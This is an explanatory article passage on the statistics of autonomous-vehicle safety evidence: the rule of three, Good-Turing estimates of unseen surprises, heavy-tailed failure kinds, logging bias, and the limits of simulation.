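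A safety case could cover more, and the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require one. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected at a hearing that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. Congress had still not settled the main questions about safety standards in August 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017 and is accepting comments until July 2027.

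### What a clean record shows

A company might argue that a kind of event must be rare because its cars have never met it. Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for working out how rare. If an event happens at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without it is

P(no events) = e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

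After 100 million miles without the event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3 per 100 million miles, or one event per 33 million miles. If the rate were that high, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no events over that distance, so the record doesn't rule out any lower rate. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars would meet an event that happens once per 33 million miles about every eight weeks. Developers would need 300 million miles without a death to rule out a rate of one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average.

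The rule works only for an event or group of events that somebody specified before looking at the record. A company can't apply it to "everything that has never happened to us", because by definition the record contains none of those events, whatever their true rate.

### How likely is the next surprise to be new?

For events that nobody has specified, developers can use a method named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. Suppose a company logs every surprise, meaning here an unsafe event that its developers had not prepared for, and sorts the log into kinds. The Good-Turing estimate is

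P(next surprise is a new kind) ≈ kinds logged exactly once / total surprises logged

If the log contains 1,000 surprises and 250 of them are the only one of their kind, the next surprise has about a 25% chance of being of a kind not yet in the log.

This works because each surprise in the log can be compared with the other 999 as if it had just occurred. Of the 1,000 surprises, 250 have no other of their kind in the log, so each of them would have been new to a log containing all the others. Roughly a quarter of surprises are therefore new to a log of this size. With 1,000 entries, chance alone usually puts the estimate off by no more than a few percentage points.

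The estimate also implies that if engineers perfectly fixed every kind of surprise in the company's log, about 25% of surprises would remain. A fleet that had one surprise per million miles would then have one per four million. The calculation doesn't measure how bad the remaining surprises would be, and they could include anything from an odd traffic cone to a collapsing bridge.

### Why fixing surprises one by one may not be enough

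*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, argues that developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. Even for the same total number of surprises, whether this approach works depends on how many different kinds there are.

Suppose a fleet meets one surprise per million miles, and the surprises come from either a thousand or a million equally common kinds. In both cases, engineers need roughly 100 million miles of driving to find the first hundred kinds. The table shows what engineers gain in each case by fixing those hundred.

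| | A thousand kinds | A million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once per | 1 billion miles | 1 trillion miles |
| Share of surprises removed by fixing 100 kinds | 10% | 0.01% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing 100 kinds | 1.11 million | 1.0001 million |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind met in a billion miles | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |

If there are a thousand kinds of unlisted event, finding and fixing them is slow but worthwhile. If there are a million kinds, the fleet is almost no safer after a billion miles of driving and about a thousand successful repairs. Koopman (2018) made the same comparison with a hundred kinds and a hundred thousand kinds. With a hundred thousand, a billion miles of testing and fixing increased the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

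Koopman's argument is less discouraging than his example suggests, for two reasons. First, real surprises are not spread evenly. If the hundred most common kinds made up 60% of them, fixing those would extend the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 2.5 million, and only later repairs would help as little as those in his example. Second, one repair may cover several related kinds, especially if the software has learned what cones, flares and waving officers have in common.

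The Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of surprises seen only once, helps developers tell which case they are in. After a billion miles and about a thousand surprises, around 370 would be the only one of their kind if there were a thousand equally common kinds, and nearly all would be if there were a million. A log with 250 one-of-a-kind surprises would be good news if the log were reliable. As far as the public record shows, no robotaxi company has released a log that would let outsiders make this calculation.

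These estimates assume that repairs work. Koopman suspects that when software is trained as a single network, developers can struggle to work out which training data will remove an unwanted behavior. He mentions Waymo's failures around school buses as a possible example but calls this speculation. According to public records, at least some of those failures had other causes, including a wrong answer from a remote agent.

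### When conditions change

These calculations assume that past driving is a fair sample of future driving, which is not true when a car moves to a new city. Koopman lists things a car might encounter in Pittsburgh, such as chairs that reserve parking spaces, students racing across a busy road from their buses just before class, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. A log from Phoenix would hardly help developers estimate how often a car would encounter such unlisted events in Pittsburgh.

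Earlier miles can also stop being good evidence when a software release changes which events the car can handle. Waymo's August 2025 release created the school-bus fault, so the millions of miles its cars had driven before then were no evidence about that fault. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. It then drives only 24 million miles on each release, and even if no event occurs in those miles, the upper bound on the rate is one event per eight million miles. Developers can reasonably give earlier miles some weight when a release changes little, but the school-bus fault shows how hard it is to know what a change will affect.

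Miles can also be the wrong unit. A fleet that drives four million miles a week covers 100 million miles in 25 weeks, which may not include a hurricane season, a hard frost or the first day of school. The number of earthquakes a fleet encounters depends on where and for how long it operates, and adding cars in the same places doesn't increase it. An earthquake also affects every car in a city at once, whereas the rule of three assumes that events are independent.

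The estimate depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds, which is a matter of judgement. One engineer might file a flare, a cone and a waving farmer as three kinds, and another might file all three as "temporary closure". If broader categories reduced the number of one-off surprises from 250 to 100, the estimate would fall from 25% to 10% without any change on the road. Similarly, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during the power failure in San Francisco, and engineers could count those crossings as 7,000 events or as one. Companies should therefore settle their categories before they count, and group events that the same repair would address.

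### Events that never reach the log

A more serious bias arises because the software that missed an event often also controls what gets recorded. Cars typically save a scene for review after hard braking, a collision, a request for help or a high anomaly score. A car that drives through warning tape without detecting it may trigger none of these, and then nothing in its records distinguishes the event from ordinary driving.

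Suppose the software registers only half of all surprises, and the other half belong to kinds that it never registers. The log gives a 25% chance that the next surprise is new. The true figure is

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 100% = 62.5%

More driving widens the gap between the estimate and the true chance, because the estimate falls towards zero as the log grows, while the true chance can never fall below 50%.

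Developers can collect reports that don't depend on the car's software, such as police citations, complaints from firefighters and passengers, and school districts' counts. Reviewers could also watch randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving, but they would need to watch a huge amount.

Developers can also use two independent sources to make a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose the fleet's log contains 40 cases in a city where a vehicle wrongly drove past a road closure, the police have recorded 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The fleet's log contains 12 of the 30 cases the police recorded, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all such cases, there were 40/0.4, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 different cases, so 42 appear on neither. The true number is probably higher, because both sources tend to include the conspicuous cases.

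Regulators could collect some of this information. Consumer Reports wants companies to report more than crashes, including whether a car left its operational design domain and whether it used remote assistance. It also wants them to report miles driven, which people outside the company need to calculate a rate.

The European Commission has also examined measurements that indicate danger without identifying its cause. In a test summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such a measurement can flag a near miss even if the software didn't identify its cause, but it would not flag a car that passed a school bus when nobody was nearby.

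### Can simulation fill the gaps?

Developers can simulate an event instead of waiting for it to happen. They can also vary it in ways that would be slow or dangerous to stage. If a scene has ten adjustable features, such as a pedestrian's speed and the angle of the sun, and each has five settings, there are about 9.8 million versions of the scene. Search software can concentrate on the versions most likely to cause trouble. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, describes a tool called BreakPoint that searches for cases that could end in a collision and feeds the results into the company's estimates of risk.

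Developers can use a classification like the one by Saffary and colleagues to find scenes that no crash report contains. They could build a test around each of the 105 pairs and 455 groups of three that its 15 classes form. These tests should uncover many hazardous combinations of familiar things, which detectors of unknown objects miss.

But none of the 9.8 million versions contains a feature that the simulator's makers left out. If pedestrians in the simulator can only walk, run or stand, no search will produce one whom another car knocks into the next lane. Generative models loosen this limit because they can produce a video of almost anything someone describes. Adejumo and colleagues generated their test videos this way, but they still had to write the scenarios themselves and took many from documented failures. A language model could propose more, including events that developers would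 never have thought of, because it has learned from far more than driving records, but it will still tend to propose events that resemble what people have written about. Koopman expects generated data to help with some combinations but bets that it won't be enough.

Developers also need a way to judge whether the car responded well in the simulator. If the simulator penalises only collisions and traffic violations, a car that drives over a fire hose in use may pass every test unless someone has thought to count that as a fault.

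A proposal submitted to the UN forum in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That would help an auditor find features the simulator lacks, such as water that can float a car, but it would help less with limitations the manufacturer hasn't noticed.

Simulated miles cannot replace real miles in the rule of three or the Good-Turing estimate. A developer can simulate a thousand floods in an afternoon to learn how often the car stops in time. Estimating how often the car will meet a flood requires weather records or real driving, but no records exist for an event that nobody has described.
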